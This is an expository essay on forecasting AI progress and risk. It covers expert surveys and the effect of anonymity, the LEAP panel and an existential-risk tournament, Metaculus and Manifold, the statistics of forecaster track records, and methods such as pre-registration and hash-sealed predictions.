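Experts on AI risk can also rank risks differently depending on the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of risks in their own specialities, then each picked three top concerns from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI came twentieth for severity but eighth among the top concerns. About 22% of the experts put AI's dangerous capabilities in their top three, although the study's specialists gave those capabilities a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (more than a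 million deaths or $100 billion in damage), according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team hand-sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Worries about alignment and control made up another 4.0%, superintelligent or sentient systems 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. If no answer fell into two of these categories, they and existential risk would total 12%, more than the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. Combining categories also produces a larger figure for misuse and overuse, which nearly 25% of answers mentioned in some form. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is still stronger than the question can support,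 because a person can worry about several things.

Low participation is another weakness. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey. AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4% by counting only analysed responses, but the 15% it reports for its own survey, by Grace and colleagues, includes people who didn't finish. Counting unfinished responses for both surveys makes the AI Impacts rate about twice as high.

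O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats, while most researchers have more ordinary concerns. If they are right, the public record overstates how much of the field is preoccupied with extinction. But they compared their survey with a general impression of the debate, not with a count of public statements. That impression may well be accurate, but journalists' preference for dramatic claims could explain the dominance of extreme voices even if no ordinary researcher is afraid to speak.

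### Forecasts that have come due

Survey forecasts can later be checked to see whether people expected too much or too little. In October 2026, Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Those who were too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were not far off.

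| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
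| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Error explains two results better than fear of social penalties does. The last row comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, which did not publish respondents' names, and the median answer there was still 28 years too late. Members of the public, who had no career in AI to protect, did worse than the experts. Caution could still have produced forecasts like these, because an expert who privately expected very fast progress might have given a lower number to avoid looking gullible.

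Todd's account of his own mistakes supports the same conclusion. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%, when it represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. When he argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, critics accused him of believing company hype, but he doesn't suggest that the criticism made him lower his forecasts.

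Todd scored only a few measures over one short period. Many of them rose together when the faster trend continued, so the misses are closer to one big surprise than to six independent ones. If progress had slowed, the same forecasts might have been too high. Most of the forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd thinks his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

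The best-known public predictions missed in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five had reached their deadlines, and four of them had failed because progress was slower than predicted. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would soon write 90% of code. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%.

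Recent high-profile predictions by famous people tended to put events too early, while surveys and panels tended to put them too late. We would expect this from AI Impacts' explanation, since a site that looks for high-profile predictions will find bold ones. Company leaders' optimism could also reflect salesmanship or better information. This evidence does not suggest that public short-range forecasts have been too cautious, at least among people prominent enough to have their forecasts tracked.

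People ridicule early forecasts, including some that turn out to be right. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted AI's recent advances in mathematics. When he did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt is rich and no longer needs a job. A postdoctoral researcher with the same opinion might have kept it to herself, and Todd's scoring would not have counted her correct forecast.

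### What these comparisons mix together

All these comparisons set one group's public statements against a different group's survey answers. O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents mostly worked in universities and research organizations, while many of the most prominent predictions came from company leaders. The groups' different jobs could explain any disagreement between them as easily as anonymity could.

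The questions also differ, sometimes in ways that even the people asking them miss. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts whose organizers first reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. They later corrected this, because the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. A company leader who gave a 23% probability of rapid progress would have been answering a different question. The date that surveys gave for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years in a single year, so a difference between a 2023 survey and a 2026 statement may only reflect a change in opinion over time.

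Vague claims create a more serious problem because they can't be included in a list of forecasts. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, for example, can't be compared with a survey's median. If a researcher writes "sooner than many expect" instead of "2030" out of fear, her forecast is missing from the public side of the comparison. The remaining forecasts come from people willing to name a date, who may well be bolder than their colleagues. The public record could therefore look bold even if many researchers are being cautious about what they say.

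Public statements can also be milder in tone than private ones. Axios asked AI leaders privately which risk worried them most and reported that almost all of them named a deadly engineered pathogen. It added that they say this in public "in more careful ways". Several had signed an open letter about AI and biological weapons the month before, so the worry was already public. The difference was in how strongly they expressed it, but Axios doesn't quote any of the private remarks.

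### Asking the same people twice

A better study would ask the same researchers the same questions with and without their names. None of the surveys above did this.

All participants would first answer anonymously. The questions would include the year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible, the probability of an AI disaster of a stated size by 2030, and a few forecasts that can be checked within a year. A month later, the investigators would randomly assign half the group to answer the same questions anonymously again. They would tell the other half, before they answered again, that their new answers would appear online with their names and employers, and would then publish those answers.

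People change their minds, and AI itself may change a lot in a month. With a random split, these changes would affect both halves equally, so any extra change in the named half would come from the prospect of publicity. That extra change might still reflect harder thinking rather than fear for reputation, as some of the changes at the Federal Reserve seem to have done. Harder thinking would be a likely explanation if the named answers got better Brier scores on the short-range forecasts, but fear for reputation would be a better one if they moved towards the consensus and got worse scores.

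Some researchers would answer anonymously and then refuse to put their names to anything. These refusals would be among the most useful results, because the investigators would already know what those researchers believed. If researchers with short timelines refused more often than those with long ones, the study would show a bias against short timelines in what people are willing to publish, and the reverse pattern would show a bias against long ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, for example, 40% and 50% willing to be named, the study would need nearly 400 people with short timelines and as many with long ones in the named half. That means about 1,600 people in total, fewer than Grace and colleagues recruited.

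Such a study would probably underestimate the effect of fear. Because somebody has to link each person's two sets of answers, a nervous employee might doubt the promise of anonymity and soften her first answer too. Others would remember what they had said and repeat it to avoid feeling dishonest. An outside organization could hold the key that links the answers and destroy it afterwards, which would help with the distrust but wouldn't stop people from repeating their earlier answers.

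A cheaper version would add one question to an existing survey, asking respondents whether the organizers may publish their answers with their names. Comparing forecasts between those who agree and those who refuse would show which views people are more willing to state publicly. It would miss the reluctance of people who agree to appear in a long list of names but would never raise the subject in an interview.

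## Anonymous panels and pseudonymous forecasting sites

Several organizations let people make AI forecasts without giving their names. An expert panel publishes the group's forecast and keeps each member's answers private, much as the Survey of Professional Forecasters does for economists. A forecasting site publishes scores beside a username, which may or may not be the person's real name. Both let a researcher state a date and a probability that would embarrass her at work under her own name, but she gives up most of the credit for being right, and readers know less about how far to trust her. Nobody has yet asked the same researchers for AI forecasts both with and without their names.

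### A tournament about existential risk

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The Institute published group medians, so an expert could give a high probability of extinction without having it published under her name. She still had an audience of fellow participants, whom she may have wanted to impress.

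The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Events can't settle that disagreement yet, but the participants also answered short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 of 172 questions that had answers. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

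| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, although neither group had to defend its numbers by name. Both also overestimated progress in green technology, so a general habit of caution would not explain both errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

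The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute had hoped that this accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. Given these results, a legislator can't choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates by checking which forecasters did better on the questions that have resolved.

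The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than forecasts that extended current trends. Readers who use only the median have less need to know who each forecaster is.

### A panel that reports every month

In June 2025 the Institute began a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

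Experts receive about $167 for each survey they complete, whatever they predict, and can win prizes for accuracy. The panel uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. For a quantity, such as AI's share of electricity use, experts give three numbers, including one they think has a 25% chance of being too high. If that number does turn out too high, the penalty per unit of error is three times what it would be if the number were too low, so experts do best by giving the number they believe.

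Large prizes for the top performers could spoil this because they encourage extreme forecasts, as Murphy and colleagues note. The economists' model of forecasting contests has the same problem. Witkowski (2021) designed contests meant to reward truthful forecasts and still identify accurate forecasters.

People with no reputation at stake may also answer carelessly. Murphy and colleagues excluded the two experts and 35 members of the public who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote explanations averaging fewer than ten words. They required both signs of carelessness because some experts finish quickly by skipping questions on which they have inside information. An employee's duty of confidentiality still applies when her name is hidden from the public.

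The panel also attracted few people from the top AI laboratories, the companies that know most. Their staff made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. Those who didn't respond may have been too busy, or so well paid that $167 didn't matter to them, or they may have doubted that their answers would stay private. The Institute has to keep each person's answers linked from month to month, and an employee who fears her company's search for leakers might not want that record to exist.

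People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these people's answers less weight to match the invited group, the overall results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for differences in opinion that aren't reflected in age, employer or the other characteristics the team measured.

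Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. This is surprising because company staff were much less sceptical than academics in the interviews by Field and colleagues. Workplace culture may affect how people talk about AI more than what they expect from it, but Field's interviewees were also anonymous, which counts against that explanation. The panel may instead have had too few of the people who disagree, since only 20 of its industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

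### What the panel predicted

In the first survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030. Only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90% by then. Todd recorded that models reached 94% in September 2026.

The panel's spring 2026 forecasts also soon looked as if they might be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April. Respondents predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours.

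The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that beats a strong professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so reporting simply that experts expect AGI in 2050 would leave out the condition that it arrives before 2100.

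These dates are much later than those given by the best-known company leaders. If many experts privately expected AGI within a few years and were afraid to say so, an anonymous panel should have revealed some of those forecasts. The panel could have missed them if the people with the shortest timelines were among the laboratory staff who didn't join.

Asking the same people repeatedly also shows whether they have changed their minds. Surveys that draw a new sample each time can't easily separate a change of mind from a change in who answered. A panel of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rating rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Panel members could change their minds in either direction without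 the headlines that followed when Kokotajlo changed his.

### Usernames, scores and play money

People forecast on Metaculus under usernames, and each username has a public profile showing its scores. They don't need a degree or to name an employer. A doctoral student can forecast AGI by 2030, or a company engineer can forecast it for 2070, without telling supervisors or colleagues.

One of the site's measures, the peer score, compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. At any moment, it is 100 times the difference between the logarithm of the probability she gave the actual outcome and the average logarithm of the probabilities the others gave it. Suppose everyone else gives an event a 60% chance and she gives it 80%. She gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points, if it happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't. If 80% is the true probability, she gains about nine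 points on average. Someone who copies the crowd scores zero, so forecasters have an incentive to disagree when they have good reason to.

Manifold is a prediction market where users trade shares in possible outcomes with play money, and the price of a share serves as the crowd's probability. A user who thinks the crowd is wrong can buy the shares it undervalues, and her profit becomes her track record.

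These sites have had mixed results on AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed an early batch of 111 questions from 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by then. Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures.

Forecasts on more recent questions have also had mixed results. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 people forecast how many entries on a list of unsolved mathematics problems would count as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The correct answer was one or fewer, and the crowd had put only about 37% on the higher options. Manifold users did much worse on a harder part of the same benchmark. At one point, they put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4% in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a market created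 by a user called "Bayesian". In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test.

Forecasts for 2025 from a separate survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

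EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which is better evidence about forecasting sites in general than a handful of questions. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas had systematic errors. A crowd that is reliable about elections and sport could therefore still be systematically wrong about AI.

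### Forecasters that have no career

A username may belong to an AI program rather than a person. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard of a Metaculus tournament in August. An AI program called laertes was first, a user called Hippopotamus_bartholomeus was third, and AI programs held five of the top ten places.

An AI program can't lose a grant or a promotion, but its forecasts of AGI might still reflect the pressures on researchers if it learned from a public record that fear had distorted. Its forecasts also can't show what researchers believe but aren't saying. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such programs now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many questions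 about AI policy take that form, such as whether a pause in training would make a disaster less likely.

### How slowly a username earns trust

A pseudonymous forecaster has to build a reputation from forecasts alone. Suppose two people answer the same questions and one is truly better, by 0.03 in average Brier score. Suppose also that the gap between their scores on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is about what we would see if they usually disagreed by 20 percentage points about events that could easily go either way.

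After *n* unrelated questions, the standard error of the average gap, meaning the typical effect of luck on it, is 0.2/√*n*. For 0.03 to be twice the standard error, *n* must be (2 × 0.2/0.03)², or about 180 resolved questions. If 20 suitable questions about AI resolve each year, collecting 180 takes nine years.

| True gap in average Brier score | Resolved questions needed | Years at 20 questions a year |
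|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | 3 |
| 0.03 | About 180 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 80 |

Even after 180 questions, the better forecaster has only about an even chance of a lead that large, because luck is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. She needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance. If the questions come in related batches of six, and the gaps within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, she needs twice as many. Several of Todd's measures rose together when AI progress accelerated, so questions about AI are likely to be related.

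*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was very small compared with the variation between questions and far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points, which was significant.

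The same arithmetic weakens the tournament's finding about accuracy and long-term risk. With 38 questions, luck would typically move the gap in the example by 0.032, slightly more than the gap itself. The tournament's ranking of individuals must therefore have been partly luck, and a noisy ranking could hide a real link between skill and views on risk. The result shows only that nobody has found a link so far.

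A high leaderboard rank can also be due to luck. On a site with 1,000 equally skilled forecasters, about 23 would beat the average by at least two standard errors through luck alone, and readers would notice those 23. The Social Science Prediction Platform (2025), where people forecast the results of studies, ranks users on one measure after only ten numerical forecasts with known results. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organizers looking for skilled forecasters to start with thousands of people if they have the resources.

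A pseudonymous forecaster can also cheat by opening several accounts. With eight accounts, she can give every possible combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions, so one account will have a perfect record. She can then reveal her name on that account and abandon the others. Even without cheating, forecasters who did well have more reason to identify themselves than those who did badly, so the records later linked to real names will look better than average.

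A forecaster's record may not last as long as the career it is meant to help. RAND, a research organization, has closed a forecasting site to which several thousand people contributed. The site remains as a read-only archive, but accounts are no longer available, so a user who had spent five years building a reputation there would have to start again elsewhere.

### Unsigned arguments

Writers on AI risk also use pseudonyms or stay anonymous on forums and in open letters. Some, including some signatories of the Right to Warn letter, have said they fear for their careers.

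Readers can't check an unnamed writer's expertise or interests. An anonymous post that dismisses AI risk could come from someone whose shares would lose value if people took the risk seriously, and an anonymous warning could come from a rival company. The letter's seven named signatories effectively vouched for the six who withheld their names, but someone who posts alone has nobody to vouch for them.

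The objection matters less when the evidence is public. LEAP's organizers corrected their 23% figure for rapid AI progress after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* credited a user called "titotal" with fully explaining the mistake. Readers didn't need to know titotal's qualifications, because they could read the survey question and follow the reasoning themselves.

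An engineer who says she has seen an alarming result inside her company, or one that makes the public warnings look silly, is in a much worse position. Readers can't repeat the test, so they have to rely on who she is, which she needs to hide. A journalist or panel organizer can check her job and vouch for it without revealing her name, but readers must then trust the intermediary.

### Small fields and thin markets

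Panel members may be identifiable even when their names are withheld. LEAP has 20 members at the five leading companies, an average of four per company, so publishing results by company and seniority could leave a group of one. Published explanations also carry clues, since the experts' explanations average 92 words, enough for a close colleague to recognize a favourite argument. LEAP also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, and it invited people recommended this way. An invitee who recommended a colleague could guess that the colleague had joined and roughly what the colleague would say.

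A larger sample and broader categories would make people harder to identify, but would also hide the differences readers most want to see, such as those between safety researchers and other staff at the same company.

Markets have a different weakness, which is that small ones are easy to manipulate. Manipulation should be expensive in a busy market with real money, because anyone who pushes a price away from the evidence gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. The Manifold market on FrontierMath had 33 traders and used play money, so someone who wanted AI to look weak or strong could easily have moved its price, at least for long enough to take a screenshot. Correcting a price for AGI in 2045 would also tie up a trader's money for nearly two decades.

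Disputes about wording can also distort forecasts. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". A forecaster who foresees a dangerous AI incident can still lose points if the incident doesn't meet the question's exact definition, so an expert may end up forecasting how a moderator will interpret the wording.

### Questions that nobody could collect on

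Prizes and markets don't work for forecasting human extinction. Suppose a share pays $1 if AI has killed everyone by 2036. The winner could never spend the dollar, so the share is worth almost nothing even to a buyer who thinks extinction has a 30% chance. Nobody could infer traders' beliefs from a price near zero.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters according to how closely they predict other forecasters' answers, which organizers can measure immediately. In one experiment on questions with verifiable answers, people rewarded this way were as accurate as people rewarded according to the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. LEAP's organizers are considering the method for questions that events can't settle.

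The method works if everyone expects the others to reach the best-supported answer, but it works badly for a researcher with unusual evidence. If she privately puts the chance of extinction at 30% and expects the others to say 3%, she scores best by saying 3%. A doubter who believes 0.01% would also score best by saying 3%. So although anonymity removes the penalty for standing apart from the group, the scoring rule creates a new one. Forecasts of smaller disasters, such as an AI incident that kills 100 people by 2030, avoid this problem because the forecasters will almost certainly be alive to be scored on the outcome.

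### The value of a name

Unnamed forecasts also attract less attention. A newspaper can print Hinton's photograph beside his estimate of the risk, and a legislative committee can ask him to defend it. They can do little of this with a pseudonymous forecaster such as Hippopotamus_bartholomeus, however good their score.

LEAP partly compensates by showing that officials would want to consult its members. Twelve had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and ten were among the 200 most-cited authors in the field. Their standing lends credibility to the group's forecast without revealing any individual member's. But the figure that reaches the public is usually the median, which would hardly change if the most alarmed tenth of the panel doubled their estimates or the least alarmed tenth halved theirs. Those members have the most to fear from publicity, and a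 committee can question one of them only if that person is willing to be named.

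## Pre-registration, sealed predictions and bets

A forecaster who is willing to be named, now or in ten years, has to show that she made her prediction before anyone knew the outcome and hasn't changed it since. Scientists do this by filing their plans with a registry. Forecasters also use digital fingerprints, dated lists and bets. These methods all make a claim harder to rewrite, but most expose her to ridicule from the first day.

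### Pre-registration

Researchers who pre-register a study file a dated plan with an outside registry before they collect data. The plan states what they expect to find, what they will measure and how they will analyse the data. If they promised to test whether a drug prevents deaths and then report only that it lowers blood pressure, anyone can look up the plan and notice the switch.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials on heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Trials also changed in other ways over those years, so registration may explain only part of the drop. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared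 ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before anyone has results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

A registered plan only deters people from departing from it if somebody reads it. For *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a letter of correction.

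The Social Science Prediction Platform applies the same idea to forecasts. Researchers post a description of a study and collect predictions before releasing the result, so nobody can claim afterwards that it was obvious. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI reviewed similarly predicted AI progress in 2025. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to automating AI research. Epoch AI describes the respondents as junior, with fairly short timelines.

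Some AI researchers now record predictions about their own experiments. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied networks of language models that exchange messages about whether a claim is true. On 23 August 2026, before the main experiment, the team predicted in writing that a tipping point would fall at 0.435, give or take 0.03. They called this pre-registration, although the dated file stayed in their own records. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), on language models that grade answers, used the term more strictly. It called 37 predictions made before the relevant runs "internal pre-commitments" because no outsider had dated them and readers couldn't verify them.

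Both teams predicted results they would have within days or weeks, and neither had much reason to fear mockery. A doctoral student who publicly registers a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 could be called a crackpot the same day. The Open Science Framework, a popular registry, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, which is long enough for a forecast about next year's benchmarks but not for one about AGI in 2035.

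### Sealing a prediction

In 1610 Galileo circulated a string of scrambled letters to claim credit for a discovery he was not ready to announce. He later rearranged them into a Latin sentence saying that the most distant planet had a triple form. He had seen Saturn's rings without recognizing them. *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, an online discussion, cites this as a forerunner of modern methods. The method was not secure, because the letters could form more than one message. The astronomer Johannes Kepler turned them into an announcement that Mars had two moons. A dishonest author could have waited to see which message proved true.

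Forecasters today can use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into a code of 64 characters. Adding a comma to the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code or to find two texts that share one. To seal a prediction, a forecaster takes these steps:

1. She writes out her claim in full, with its event, date, probability and rule for settling it.
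2. She has a computer generate about 100 random characters and adds them to the end.
3. She calculates the hash of the whole text and posts it somewhere she can't backdate, such as a busy public forum.
4. She stores the exact text and the random characters, preferably offline.
5. On the day she has chosen, she publishes both. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

The random characters stop people from guessing the claim behind the hash. If everyone knew that the forecaster's claim had the form "a *p*% chance of AGI by year *y*", a rival could try 101 percentages and 50 years, calculate all 5,050 hashes in well under a second, and find the match. With 100 random characters on the end, the rival would have to guess those too, which is practically impossible. But if the forecaster loses the characters, she can no longer prove what she wrote.

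The method also has to stay secure for as long as the prediction stays sealed. George's *Sealed Predictions* quotes a LessWrong user called Quirinus_Quirrell, who posted the hash of a prediction in January 2011 because he wasn't ready to raise the subject. He used an older method, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash, so a cheat could now seal two opposite predictions with one hash and reveal whichever came true.

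The person who started the discussion about sealing was thinking of people who believe they know how to build AGI and consider their method too dangerous to publish. Sealing would let them claim credit later without helping anyone build AGI now. It would also protect the reputation of a researcher who fears ridicule, because her colleagues would know only that she had made a prediction until she opened it. Legislators would know no more than that either, so a sealed warning of a disaster in 2032 couldn't help anyone prevent it.

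### Revealing only the hits

A forecaster can leave a sealed prediction unopened, and she has good reason to do so if it turns out wrong. Suppose she seals ten predictions on unrelated subjects, each with a 30% chance of coming true. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so she has about a 97% chance of at least one success to reveal. If she seals enough predictions, at least one is likely to come true even when each is a long shot.

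| Predictions sealed | Chance of at least one hit at 30% each | Chance of at least one hit at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% |

Suppose a forecaster seals ten predictions about events that each have a 30% chance of happening. On average, three will come true. If she reveals only those three, she will seem to have exceptional foresight. If she reveals all ten, readers can judge her by what she wrote. If she gave each event a 30% chance, her Brier score would average 0.21 (lower is better), which is what an honest forecaster should expect for such events. If she said each event would happen, it would average 0.7.

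Readers should therefore ignore a single revealed prediction unless they know how many others its author sealed. The author can help by announcing at the start that the prediction is the fourth of ten and that she will open all ten on the same day. George built a web app to enforce this. Users can't edit or delete a sealed claim, and the app publishes it on a date they set in advance. As George acknowledges, the app's operator could read the claims early, so a nervous employee would have to trust a stranger. A user could also open a second account for predictions she might want to disown.

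*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure for a harder kind of forecast, predicting which biomedical topics will grow quickly. Gracia's company makes software that picks exactly 20 topics for each list, so it can't improve its chances by naming more. A timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is hard to alter, shows that each list existed by a certain date. Gracia also wrote down what would count as success or failure, and promised to publish the result if the lists do no better than chance.

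The procedure includes a comparison with luck, which most forecasters leave out. In a test on past data, 85 of the software's 120 picks grew fast enough to count as successes. Random picks from all topics would have produced about two successes, and random picks from the software's own shortlist about 27, so the software looks either 47 times or three times better than luck. Gracia prefers the shortlist comparison, and warns that the software's developers already knew how the topics had turned out. The six sealed lists, due to be judged in 2029 and 2030, will be a fairer test. A sealed forecast that AI will master some benchmark needs the same comparison, because a correct forecast means little if AI masters most benchmarks within a year or two.

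Forecasting contests between AI programs already use sealing. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), each program commits to a hash of its probabilities and a random secret before a deadline, then reveals both, so no program can copy a competitor's answer. A panel of human experts could do the same, so that each member would answer without knowing a famous colleague's forecast. Members would still know the published consensus, though, and could not learn from one another before answering.

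### Lists that forecasters score themselves

Some people publish their predictions and review them later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks the technology industry promises too much too soon, posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

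Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than". He wrote that a robot as intelligent and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. That prediction will be right if the robot arrives in 2048, later or never. A prediction of this form can fail only if progress is fast. Some of his predictions also set a latest date. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He considers this prediction correct because of large language models, but admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be.

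Brooks scores his own predictions, which gives him some freedom in how he judges them. He sometimes counts himself right when a technology seems to have arrived early but differs from what its makers promised, as with robotaxis that call on human helpers. In mid-2026, he also marked seven predictions as settled before their dates, including one that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he relaxed his definition to include taxis with remote human helpers, which made it harder for him to be right, and still judged that they would miss the date. Both choices are defensible, but an opponent scoring the same list might not have made either of them.

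Brooks also recalls people taking "great offense" in 2018 when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. The reaction did him no obvious harm, but by then he had worked in AI for 42 years and had founded companies.

People who expect rapid progress publish lists of predictions too. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025), who both work for the Center for AI Safety, gave probabilities for more than 30 events. They gave a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take humans at least eight hours, and a 75% chance that the world economy will double within some four-year period ending before 2041.

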